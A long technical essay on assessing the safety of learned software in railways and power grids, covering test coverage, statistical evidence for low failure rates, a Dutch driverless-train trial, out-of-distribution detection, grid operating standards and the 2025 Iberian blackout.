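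Engineers therefore screen the losses with a quick approximation and simulate only the worst in full. For each line that might trip, they calculate in advance what share, d, of its flow would move to each other line:

flow after the loss = flow before + d × flow on the lost line

If three identical parallel lines carry 300 megawatts each and one trips, half of its power shifts to each of the other two (d = 0.5), so each then carries 300 + 0.5 × 300 = 450 megawatts. The software repeats this calculation for the loss of every line, ranks the losses by severity, and runs full simulations starting with the most severe, stopping when several in a row cause no problem.

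A common score squares each line's load as a fraction of its limit and adds up the results, which can rank a harmless loss above a dangerous one. Suppose one loss leaves ten lines at 80% of their limits and another leaves one line at 120% and nine at 50%. The first scores 6.4 and the second 3.7, although only the second overloads a line. Raising the fractions to the eighth power instead gives 1.7 and 4.3, which ranks the overload first. The approximation also ignores voltage, so engineers need a separate screen for losses that leave every flow acceptable but cause the voltage to collapse.

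Engineers mostly rely on judgement to choose which pairs of line failures to test. They pick lines that share a tower or a substation, or that back each other up. The North American planning standard lets them study only the events they expect to be most severe, as long as they record their reasons. But in August 2003, overgrown trees caused three Ohio lines to trip within 36 minutes. The lines ran on separate routes, so engineers could not have found this shared cause by checking which lines share towers.

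An assessor can check the screen by fully simulating a random sample of the pairs it rejected. If none of 3,000 sampled pairs causes a problem, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 rejected pairs is dangerous. With nearly 50 million rejected pairs, up to about 50,000 could still be dangerous, so random checks can't replace a good reason for each exclusion.

The line-switching program makes the task larger, because each switch changes the shares d. If it considers 100 possible actions, it has to check a million single losses before choosing one. Its test states must also include grids with several lines already out, because a program tested only on intact grids may first have to handle a damaged one during an emergency.

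### Sampling what an inverter must ride through

Type tests of inverters face a smaller version of the same problem. IEEE 1547-2018, the American standard for equipment on local networks, defines bands of voltage and how long an inverter must stay connected in each. These are the bands for its most demanding category:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | What the inverter must do | For at least |
|---|---|---|
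| 110 to 120% | Pause its output without disconnecting | 12 seconds |
| 88 to 110% | Operate normally | No limit |
| 70 to 88% | Keep supplying current | 20 seconds |
| 50 to 70% | Keep supplying current | 10 seconds |
| Under 50% | Pause its output without disconnecting | 1 second |

Similar bands apply to frequency. The laboratory connects a sample inverter to a power supply that imitates the grid. It then moves the voltage or frequency into a band, holds it there and checks the response. It can't try every voltage, but an inverter's protection normally follows written thresholds, so tests just above and below each threshold reveal most errors. A neural network has no written thresholds to test in this way.

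Real faults change several conditions at once. Testing every combination of four values each for voltage, duration, output power, the jump in the voltage wave and the strength of the local grid would take 1,024 tests, but 16 well-chosen tests can cover all 160 pairs of values from two different conditions. The tests must include the jump, because the older tests used to certify the inverters that tripped during the Blue Cut fire did not check that the inverters ignored it.

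### Challenging a coverage claim

An assessor should ask who chose the attributes and what they started from. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) offers a good method and applies it to a self-parking car. The method starts from a hazard, traces its causes with a fault tree and turns each contributing condition into an attribute. Every attribute then has a reason, and a hazard without any attribute is easy to spot.

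In the paper, software also adjusts the limits of each attribute using simulation records, and the printed results show why an expert has to check those limits. If fog is measured as visibility in metres, as it is in the paper's list, one rule permits operation in heavier rain when visibility is below 2,615 metres but forbids it in clearer air. The simulated runs may have produced this pattern by chance, but no engineer would defend such a limit.

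The assessor should then ask how the developer weighted the tests. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, which uses train operation as its example, Wiesbrock (2026) objects that combinatorial tests ignore how often each situation occurs, so their pass rate says nothing about performance in service. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 encounters with people:

| Condition | Share of real encounters | Tests | Missed |
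|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 500 | 5 |
| Dry night | 9% | 300 | 15 |
| Rainy night | 1% | 200 | 40 |

The detector missed 6% of the people in the tests. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, the miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.55%.

Wiesbrock prefers to draw the tests in their real proportions from the start, but accepts reweighting the results if those proportions are well known. Reweighting seems better for rare dangers, because a proportional set of 1,000 tests would include only ten rainy nights, too few to estimate a miss rate of 20% with any precision. Misses should also be weighted by harm. If missing a lorry on a crossing endangers ten times as many people as missing a pedestrian, each missed lorry should count ten times as much.

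The European Union Aviation Safety Agency already asks for data that are complete, meaning they span the operational design domain, and representative, meaning they follow its expected distribution. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) checked whether simulated aircraft encounters were representative. The data covered about 90% of the bands for the height difference between two aircraft, but in most encounters the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other in height, a far larger share than the target distribution called for. The match to the target was a clear failure by one statistical measure and good by another. An applicant should therefore name the measure and the pass mark before looking at the data, and justify the target distribution, which in this case rested on expert assumptions.

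It also matters whether the developer kept the test set out of development. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so splitting them at random puts near-copies of the training images into the test set. Bätz and colleagues avoided this by taking the training and test images from different places, and they do not publish the correct answers for the test images.

Even a secret test set becomes less reliable if the developer uses it repeatedly. Suppose 20 versions of a detector each have a true miss rate of 4%, and the developer tries them all on the same 500 encounters with people. If their misses are independent, the best-scoring version will, by chance, miss only about 12 people, or 2.4%. The freight train design has one learned channel in each of its three modules. If the developer used that version in all three and submitted 2.4% as its miss rate, the calculated hazard rate would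 be about 4.6 times too low. The assessor should therefore keep a final test set, recorded on lines the developer has never used, and use it only once, on the version that will go into service.

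## Working out how much trouble-free operation is enough

The most direct way to check a hazard rate is to run the system and count its dangerous failures. If a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, its chance of getting through T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, an assessor looks for the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3 ÷ T

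Under the rule of three, an assessor who sees no failures in T hours can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. The table applies this rule to a fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year.

| Rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (loosest SIL 1 limit) | 300,000 | 22 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (loosest SIL 3 limit) | 30 million | 6 years |
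| 10⁻⁹ (strictest SIL 4 limit) | 3 billion | 600 years |

A single train would need 60 years to show even the first of these rates. One failure raises the required operating time by more than half, from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. A system that only just meets a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour will usually not pass the test, because it has a 95% chance of at least one failure in 30 million hours. To have a 90% chance of no failures, its true failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the target.

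The rule makes four assumptions that are hard to satisfy: a constant failure rate, test hours that resemble future service, unchanged software, and someone who notices every failure. A detector that fails only on rainy nights can run for any number of dry days without a failure. If the developer retrains the software every six months, the fleet collects only 2.5 million hours on each version, so the bound on that version's failure rate stays at 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, however many years the trains have been running. Staff can easily overlook the detector's failure to detect a person who steps off the track in time, and if they notice only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/T.

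### What ten hours in the Netherlands showed

Between June and September 2025, the Dutch railway company NS ran a converted passenger train at GoA 4 between Hengelo and Enschede, on eight kilometres of line shared with ordinary traffic. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 runs, covering about 392 km in 9 hours 45 minutes of automatic driving. All the runs were in daylight, mostly in dry weather with a little light to moderate rain. The train carried no passengers, and a safety driver on board could take over at any time.

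Once the software was stable, the train could operate automatically for a full day. It followed its timetable, stopped in the right places, coupled and uncoupled, and shut itself down. It could also determine its position as soon as it started, whereas earlier automatic trains often had to drive over a trackside beacon first. A remote driver in Utrecht, 116 km away, could stop the train and then drive it.

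In the first week, engineers had to update several systems at once and struggled to trace faults, while maintenance work kept changing the track shown on the digital map. The safety driver took over when the train lost its position, failed to restart after a station stop or, early on, approached an obstacle. The report doesn't give the frequency of these takeovers. Later problems were mostly excessive caution, such as slowing for people standing safely behind the platform line.

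Even a flawless record of that length would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per hour, or one failure every three and a quarter hours. Reaching the loosest SIL 1 limit would take about 31,000 such summers. The 49 runs also exclude those that staff drove manually because of technical or operational restrictions, so they don't represent everything the team attempted.

The evidence on obstacle detection is even weaker. The team drove towards a mannequin in a reflective vest on a shunting track at 20 km/h in dry daylight, and reports at least ten runs with no missed obstacles. Ten successes in a row are consistent with a system that misses one mannequin in four. The cameras used on the moving train reliably detected a person at up to 50 metres, which by the team's calculation is enough to stop from 34 km/h. On the main line the train went much faster (the report gives its top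 speed as 125 km/h in one place and 80 km/h in another). It needs 247 metres to stop from 80 km/h, so for most of the route obstacle detection depended on the safety driver.

A trial like this is good at finding frequent faults. A fault that affects one run in ten has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 49 runs, while one that affects one run in 1,000 has a 5% chance. The trial showed that the parts can work together on a real railway, and it exposed the map and restart problems before anyone depended on the system. Braakman and colleagues say that the demonstrator isn't ready for deployment.

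### The 1993 argument against relying on tests

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how little a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion of the software, they calculated that

chance of t more hours without failure = T ÷ (T + t)

after T failure-free hours. Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To expect a billion hours with even odds, the observer must first watch a billion. They mention a safety processor for urban trains with a required limit of 10⁻¹² per hour, which would take the fleet in the table 600,000 years to confirm by the rule of three.

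Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion that same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a flight system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the most frequent faults show up first and each later repair improves the software less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. A good development process helps only modestly. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer with no other information should still assume a one in twelve chance that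 the next one will be unsuccessful.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) disagree both with engineers who concluded that numerical targets for software are pointless and with those who concluded that regulators are right to certify aircraft software on good practice alone. They also deny having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because what an assessor can show depends on the system and the available evidence. This matters for rail, where the proposed targets for obstacle detection range from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Three weeks of fleet operation could confirm the loosest target, if the fleet were allowed to run.

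### Adding what engineers already know

A developer usually has evidence before the system first runs, and Bayesian inference can combine it with the operating record. The usual method requires the assessor to state in advance how likely each possible failure rate is. When no failures occur, those guesses can largely determine the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor might say only, "I am 90% confident that the rate is no higher than ε", and the method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved that, for a clean record, the worst case has just two possibilities. Either the rate is exactly ε, or it is barely above the limit p that the system must meet. If θ is the prior confidence, the failure-free time needed for 95%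 confidence is

T = ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)

For a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour and an ε of 10⁻⁹, this gives:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5 million | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 30 million | 6 years |
| 10% | 52 million | 10 years |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required hours of trouble-free operation by three quarters, while weak prior evidence raises them above what the rule of three requires. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Under the classical method, showing that the cars matched the fatality rate of human drivers took 275 million fatality-free miles. It took 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer, and 476 million with 10% confidence.

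The assessor therefore has to check what justifies the 90%. It might be defensible for a short conventional program that engineers can verify line by line, such as a supervisor that limits speed to the distance confirmed as clear, but not for a neural network that already misses 4% of obstacles in tests. A failure also adds more to the required operation under this method. In another of the car examples, with one fatality on record, it required 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a common version of Bayesian inference that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. This is because, in the worst case, a good system almost never fails, so a single failure is strong evidence that the system is bad.

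The method can also apply evidence to new conditions, but the evidence then counts for much less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has run without failure in winter and now has to run in summer. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The Dutch train has the opposite problem, because it ran in summer and nobody could argue that winter is as easy.

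Similar reasoning applies to software updates. In the car example from Zhao and colleagues, after 69 million trouble-free miles, a new version needs another 19 million if engineers are 99% sure it is no worse than the old one, or 170 million if they are only 80% sure.

### Getting more evidence from each hour

In shadow mode, the software runs on a train with a human driver, receives live sensor data and records what it would have done, but controls nothing. A fleet of 1,000 ordinary trains could collect 5 million hours a year this way without adding any risk.

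Someone then has to decide which of the recorded decisions were right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) sets out how to do this for a car's safety monitor, and the same logic applies to a train. If nobody intervened, later recordings show whether the track was clear. If the driver braked, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their model. Shadow mode can't reveal a person whom both the driver and the software missed, unless something else records them. The reconstruction is harder for a grid program, because once the operator chooses a different switching action from the program's, every later state of the grid differs from the one the program would have produced.

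The records need to show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad found that a log listing four failures without recording whether they were false alarms or missed hazards can support a dangerously optimistic claim, even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously. A large number of records can also mislead, because a train processing ten images a second would log the 50,000 decisions in their example in 83 minutes, mostly from nearly identical scenes.

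Near misses provide more events to count than accidents do, and the survey of Serbian drivers recorded almost five for every collision with a person. But near misses predict accidents only if the ratio between the two stays the same, and software changes can alter it. Take-overs by safety drivers have the same limitation, and Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on their trend. In the Dutch trial, interventions became rarer as engineers repaired the map and the links between systems, but this decline is little evidence of how often the cameras would miss a person.

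Accelerated testing stages rare events instead of waiting for them. If a train meets an obstacle every 12 hours, a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ corresponds to 2.5 million consecutive encounters without a miss. One train running around the clock would take about 3,400 years to meet that many obstacles, compared with 24 years on a test track that staged one every five minutes.

Testers can save more time by concentrating on the hardest conditions and then reweighting the results, as in the earlier example of rainy nights. This method, called importance sampling, works only if the developer knows how common each condition is. If rainy nights make up 3% of encounters instead of the assumed 1%, their calculated contribution is a third of what it should be.

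Accelerated testing helps grid software much more than train software. Butler and Finelli showed that very low failure rates become testable when a system makes few decisions and a computer can test each one quickly. A switching program that acts once an hour would need 30 million simulated decisions without a failure to show a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. One computer could finish in 35 days if each decision took a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that fast simulation shifts the doubt to whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program's answers are judged correctly. A grid simulator can rely on known physics, but a train simulator has to generate realistic images, such as people in the rain.

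### Splitting the rate among safeguards

If two safeguards fail independently, engineers can test each one alone. Each needs about 3,000 tests without a miss to show that it misses at most one event in 1,000. Testing the two together to show that both miss the same event at most once in a million would take about 3 million tests. The freight train design of Gleirscher and colleagues, which has six voting channels, depends on this reduction in testing.

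Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, showed how much a reliability estimate can depend on assuming that programs fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, run once a second, and cause a system failure only when at least two fail together. If their failures are independent, the system fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour, but if they are not, the rate could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred per hour. To prove by testing that the programs are independent enough, engineers would have to show that joint failures are as rare as the target itself, which would take as many hours of testing as they had hoped to avoid.

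A separate safety monitor doesn't remove this problem either. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* that nobody can estimate how well a monitor works without considering the particular vehicle it watches, because its value depends on which of that vehicle's mistakes it catches.

### Approving a limited period at a time

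A regulator doesn't have to be sure about the whole life of a fleet on the first day. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that this explains how aircraft certification works in practice. If q is the probability that the software has no dangerous faults at all, and f is its chance of failing on each flight if it does have one, then

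chance of n flights without failure = q + (1 − q) × (1 − f)ⁿ

If q is 99%, the chance never drops below 99%, however many flights follow. Test flights address the remaining doubt for perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are in service, and operation during those months provides the evidence for the next six.

The first term drops out for a learned obstacle detector, because everyone knows that it has faults. Under the 1993 formula, a system with a million failure-free hours then has only a 10% chance of reaching ten million without a failure. Getting there in small steps doesn't change that chance, but it does limit how many trains are running when the failure happens.

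Bishop and colleagues turn this into a rule for growing a fleet. They calculate how much longer the fleet can operate before the risk of an accident exceeds an agreed level, and extend that limit as safe operation accumulates. They class a driverless metro among the easiest cases, because its fleet is small and its surroundings are protected, and private cars among the hardest. A regional train falls between the two, with a small fleet on an open line. Under the simple formula, if an authority accepted a 1% risk of a dangerous failure and credited the train with a million clean hours in shadow mode, it could approve about 10,000 hours of driverless service, enough to run two trains for a year. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) derives worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation that could replace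 this formula.

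## Providing for conditions outside the tested range

A fleet will eventually meet conditions that nobody tested, however many hours it has run. For example, heavy snow might fall on a line whose operational design domain (ODD) excludes snow. Because the ODD defines that limit in advance, a sensor can detect the snow and the train can react.

Sometimes every listed condition holds, but the camera shows something unlike any training image, such as a trampoline on the track. No instrument directly measures how unfamiliar an image is. Software can estimate this, but will miss some strange images and flag some ordinary ones.

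The worst case is an unlisted hazard that leaves the inputs looking normal. For example, water may have hollowed out an embankment beneath rails that still look straight. Nothing on board responds, because every reading is within its limits and the image looks ordinary. The railway can only make such hazards rarer, through inspections and generous margins, and add each one to the list once it is known.

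### Watching the limits of the ODD

A monitor compares each measured condition with its permitted range, so the developer has to allow for measurement errors. If the visibility sensor can read 10% too high, the regional train must slow down when the sensor shows 1,100 metres, or it may run at 120 km/h when visibility is below 1,000 metres.

Reacting also takes time. Suppose the train runs at 120 km/h into a fog bank where visibility is 300 metres. With two seconds to react and braking at 0.7 m/s², the train needs about 20 seconds to slow enough that it could stop within 300 metres, and it travels 560 metres in that time. If a person comes into view during those 20 seconds, the train can't stop before reaching them. A visibility sensor beside the line could report the fog before the train gets there.

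Crossing a limit need not stop the train. The developer can give it several modes, for example:

| What the train detects | Mode | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility between 300 and 1,000 m | Normal | Run at up to 60 km/h, as the ODD permits |
| The long-range camera has failed | Degraded | Slow down until it can stop within the range of the remaining sensors |
| Snow | Degraded | Run at up to 40 km/h to the next station and wait there |
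| An object it can't identify on the track | Remote control | Stop, and let a remote driver look at the images and decide |
| It no longer knows its position | Fallback state | Stop and wait for staff |

Each mode needs its own ODD and its own tests. Running at a reduced speed of 40 km/h in snow is safe only if the developer has shown that the sensors still detect people at 110 metres in snow.

The train also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. With a single threshold at 1,000 metres, it would keep braking and accelerating whenever visibility hovered around that value. It could instead wait to speed up until visibility has stayed above 1,200 metres for five minutes.

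### Where stopping is dangerous

Railway engineers usually treat a stopped train as safe, since the signalling keeps other trains away from it. There are important exceptions, such as a fire in a tunnel. In November 2000, a burning funicular train stopped in a tunnel at Kaprun in Austria, and 155 people died. On many trains, the driver can override the passenger alarm to get out of a tunnel before stopping.

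A train that stops on a bridge may have no walkway beside it, and one that stops on a level crossing blocks ambulances. Passengers can also make a safe stop dangerous by leaving the train. In March 2018, people stuck for hours on trains near Lewisham in London climbed down onto the track, beside a rail that carries the traction current. A train without staff has nobody on board to persuade passengers to stay.

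The right response depends on the cause. In a tunnel, a train should brake for an obstacle ahead but keep going if there is a fire on board. An alarm triggered by an unfamiliar image doesn't show whether the cause is an obstacle or a dirty lens, so the developer has to choose a response that is tolerable for both.

One remedy is to mark places where the train should avoid stopping on its map, and to check before it enters each one that it can get through. A train travelling at 40 km/h takes four and a half minutes to pass through a three-kilometre tunnel. It needs working brakes, a reliable position and sensors that cover 110 metres throughout that time, as well as free track beyond the exit. If any of these is in doubt, the train should wait outside.

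### What remote driving needs from the radio link

A remote driver can move a stopped train to a safer place, as one did from 116 kilometres away in the Dutch trial. But the driver sees the track after a delay, and the brake command takes time to reach the train. Every second of delay adds 11 metres to the stopping distance at 40 km/h and 33 metres at 120 km/h. If the link adds half a second and the driver takes one and a half seconds to react, a train travelling at 40 km/h still stops within 110 metres.

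Remote driving also needs enough radio capacity for video. One compressed high-definition stream takes several megabits a second. GSM-R, the radio system on most European main lines, was built for voice and short messages and carries only a small fraction of that, so remote driving depends on public mobile networks or on GSM-R's 5G-based successor. Compression saves capacity by discarding fine detail, which makes distant people harder to see.

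The train has to detect a frozen picture, so every image needs a time stamp, like the readings from a grid. If no fresh image or command arrives for about a second, the train should brake by itself. If this happens once an hour on average, a ten-minute remote run has a 15% chance of an unplanned stop, possibly in the tunnel that the driver was trying to leave. The ODD for remote driving should therefore include radio coverage along the route.

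The number of remote drivers matters too, because trains often stop for the same reason. If a snowstorm stops 100 trains and five remote drivers need ten minutes for each, the last train waits more than three hours for a driver. In a power cut, the radio masts may also fail once their batteries run out.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, mostly measure either distance or uncertainty. For distance, the software describes each image by a list of numbers from inside the neural network. Over the training images it calculates their averages, μ, and a matrix, Σ, of how they vary together. The distance of a new image x is then

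d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

For example, an image might be described by two numbers, the brightness of the sky and of the ground, each measured in standard deviations from its average. They usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of, say, 0.9. An image in which both are 2 above average has a distance of 2.1. An image of fresh snow under a dark sky, with the ground 2 above average and the sky 2 below, has a distance of 8.9 because the combination is unusual, even though neither value is unusual alone.

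The other approach uses the model's uncertainty. A single network's confidence is a poor guide, because a network whose only classes are "person" and "clear track" has to divide 100% between them even if the image shows neither. Comparing several networks works better. In the dark tunnel of the Norwegian track-finding experiment, one network had high confidence in its output, but the outputs of the other two contradicted it. This method can't detect an error if all the networks give the same wrong answer.

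Researchers often score a detector by the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods on networks trained on everyday photographs. The best that needed no retraining scored about 96% on images very different from the training data, but only about 78% on unfamiliar images that resembled it.

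Even 96% is far too low for a train, because it makes so many checks. At ten checks a second, a train with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would stop needlessly every 2.8 hours, or about 1,800 times in a year of 5,000 operating hours. Limiting needless stops to one a year would require a rate of one in 180 million.

The developer can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the detector will miss more unfamiliar images. At a threshold that gives one false alarm per 100,000 familiar images, a detector with an overall score of 96% would flag under 4% of unfamiliar images, and one with an overall score of 78% would flag fewer than one in 1,000. To flag 90% of them, a detector would need an overall score of about 99.996%. An applicant who reports only the overall score therefore hasn't shown that the detector is useful. These estimates assume that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar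 images follow bell curves of equal width. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, so the developer should measure the detection rate at the threshold the train will use.

Most of the detector's alarms will be false. If a truly strange object appears once in 1,000 hours and the detector catches nine in ten such objects, it will raise about 400 false alarms for each real one.

False alarms would be less disruptive if the train slowed down at the first alarm and sent the image to a control centre. With 1,000 trains running, the centre would get 360 images an hour, which six people could check at a minute each. Nearly all the images would be harmless, so the railway would have to measure how many real objects the reviewers miss, as with grid operators who review a program's proposals.

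Grid inputs are easier to check against the tested range because each number has a known meaning. A switching program trained with at most two lines out of service can count how many are out. But it is most likely to encounter five lines out during an emergency, when the operator has the least time to take over.

### Grid states without known limits

Requirement R4 of TOP-004-2, a former North American standard whose text NERC (2008) filed with the federal energy regulator, covered grids in an "unknown operating state", meaning any state for which nobody had determined valid operating limits. An operator who entered such a state was in an emergency, whatever the meters showed, and had 30 minutes to return to "proven reliable power system limits".

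R1 required operators to stay within their limits, and R2 and R3 required them to withstand the loss of one element and certain multiple losses. But an operator without valid limits can't tell whether it meets R1, so R4 treated not knowing the limits as a danger in itself.

Suppose studies show that a group of lines can carry 3,000 megawatts when all are in service and 2,200 with any one out. A storm then disconnects two, and the rest carry 2,000 megawatts. No line is overloaded, but nobody has studied how much power the remaining lines can carry before distant generators fall out of step with each other. R4 required the operator to act without waiting to see whether the grid held, for example by reconnecting a line or by cutting the flow to a level that studies had shown to be safe for an even worse outage.

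An operator that had entered an unknown state had to keep evidence, such as logs and voice recordings, that it had recovered within 30 minutes. This requirement was weak because it relied on somebody noticing the unknown state first, and an operator that believed the old limits still applied would have had nothing to record.

### What replaced the 30-minute rule

NERC retired R4 when it merged eight standards on transmission operations into three. Ontario's grid operator, the Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO), objected. In comments printed with the replies in NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2015), it asked how a company can know that it has exceeded a limit if nobody set one for the conditions it is in. The drafters made no changes. They replied that operators always have something to follow, because an operating plan will give guidance on adjusting the limits whenever no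 valid set is in force. IESO had already said that it could find no requirement for a plan to contain such guidance. NERC's white paper said that operators must re-establish stability limits when changes in the grid make them invalid, but a white paper isn't binding.

Other companies asked for looser rules in their comments to NERC. Con Edison and National Grid wanted two hours between assessments of the grid instead of 30 minutes, and pointed out that another standard gave them two hours to restore functions after evacuating a control room. The Northeast Power Coordinating Council proposed a longer interval for an operator who can't run the assessment but is in a "known state". The drafters kept the 30 minutes but added that an operating plan could allow an operator to rely on an earlier assessment if conditions haven't changed significantly. That is reasonable when the grid is stable, but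 an operator whose tools have failed may be wrong about what has changed.

The regulator approved the new standards in Order 817, which appeared as the Federal Register's *Transmission Operations Reliability Standards and Interconnection Reliability Operations and Coordination Reliability Standards* (2015). It agreed with IESO that an operator must not enter an unknown state, and that the new TOP-001-3 had no requirement to derive or verify limits within a set time. It still found the matter covered by several rules together:

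- Requirement R13 of TOP-001-3 is the duty to ensure an assessment every 30 minutes, mentioned earlier.
- Requirement R14 makes them start an operating plan if the assessment shows that a limit has been exceeded.
- A separate standard, FAC-011-2, requires the method for setting limits to ensure stability and to reflect current or expected conditions, including lines that are out of service.

The replacement is better at discovering trouble, because operators have to assess the grid all the time and not only after they recognise an unknown state. But it is less effective at forcing a response, because an operator can assess the grid every 30 minutes against a stability limit that no longer applies and find no violation. It also allows a slower response. If the next assessment is 30 minutes away and the operating plan then allows another 30, the grid can spend an hour in a state that under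 R4 would have had to end within 30 minutes.

IESO had the better argument. The regulator could have kept both rules, because an assessment every 30 minutes doesn't conflict with a duty to return to proven levels when the limits are unknown. The developer of a switching program can still build R4 into the software. Before each action, the program would check that it has valid limits for the current arrangement of lines. If it doesn't, it would stop optimising, alert the operator and propose only actions that reduce flows towards proven levels.

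### Why a grid cannot stop

Demand and generation have to match every second on a grid, so the nearest equivalent of stopping a train is a blackout.

Switching off the program leaves the grid in whatever state the program created, and undoing its last action may not help. If the program opened a line and another has since tripped, closing the first may overload something else. The fallback for a grid is therefore a further action, such as moving generation or, as a last resort, cutting off some customers to keep the rest supplied. Under R5 of TOP-004-2, operators had to make every effort to stay connected to their neighbours, but could take the actions they judged necessary if staying connected put them in imminent danger of breaking a limit.

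Engineers have to prepare these actions for specific dangers, because an action that fixes one problem can worsen another. This happened in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two from unaffected countries, whose final report came out in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind. The cause was excessive voltage, whereas operators had prepared mainly for a shortage of generation.

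Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it and lower the voltage.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had studied the day in advance. Its daily calculations always assume that all power stations meet their obligations (Red Eléctrica, 2025). It had scheduled ten units to control voltage, three nuclear and seven gas-fired, but Strategic Energy reports that one became unavailable on 27 April and nobody replaced it. EPRI, an American research institute, notes that ten was the lowest number scheduled in 2025.

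ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's own presentation, shows that several things then went wrong together. Power began to oscillate across the grid, and operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations with agreed measures that also reduced the load on the lines. This raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. Operators had to switch shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some when voltage was low during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected.

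Many solar and wind plants made matters worse by absorbing reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. For example, a plant that produces 500 megawatts and absorbs 100 units of reactive power will absorb only 50 when its output falls to 250 megawatts, however high the voltage is. Some conventional power stations also absorbed less than the rules required. These rules applied only 75% of the time, didn't specify how quickly a station must respond, and carried no financial penalty.

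The collapse itself took seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

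Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Automatic defence systems then cut off customers, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. But cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage, so it couldn't stop a collapse driven by high voltage.

Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, but generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. A Spanish operator could therefore be within the limit and still be five kilovolts or less from losing generators. Portugal's limit of 420 kilovolts would have left a margin of at least 15.

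The official scale for grading incidents barely reflected the warning signs. The panel's chapter on the scale, reposted in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), records that Spanish voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but a violation must last more than 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations did not violate any of the scale's criteria. The scale is meant for reporting, not for control-room alarms, but a program that used its thresholds as limits would have detected no voltage problem.

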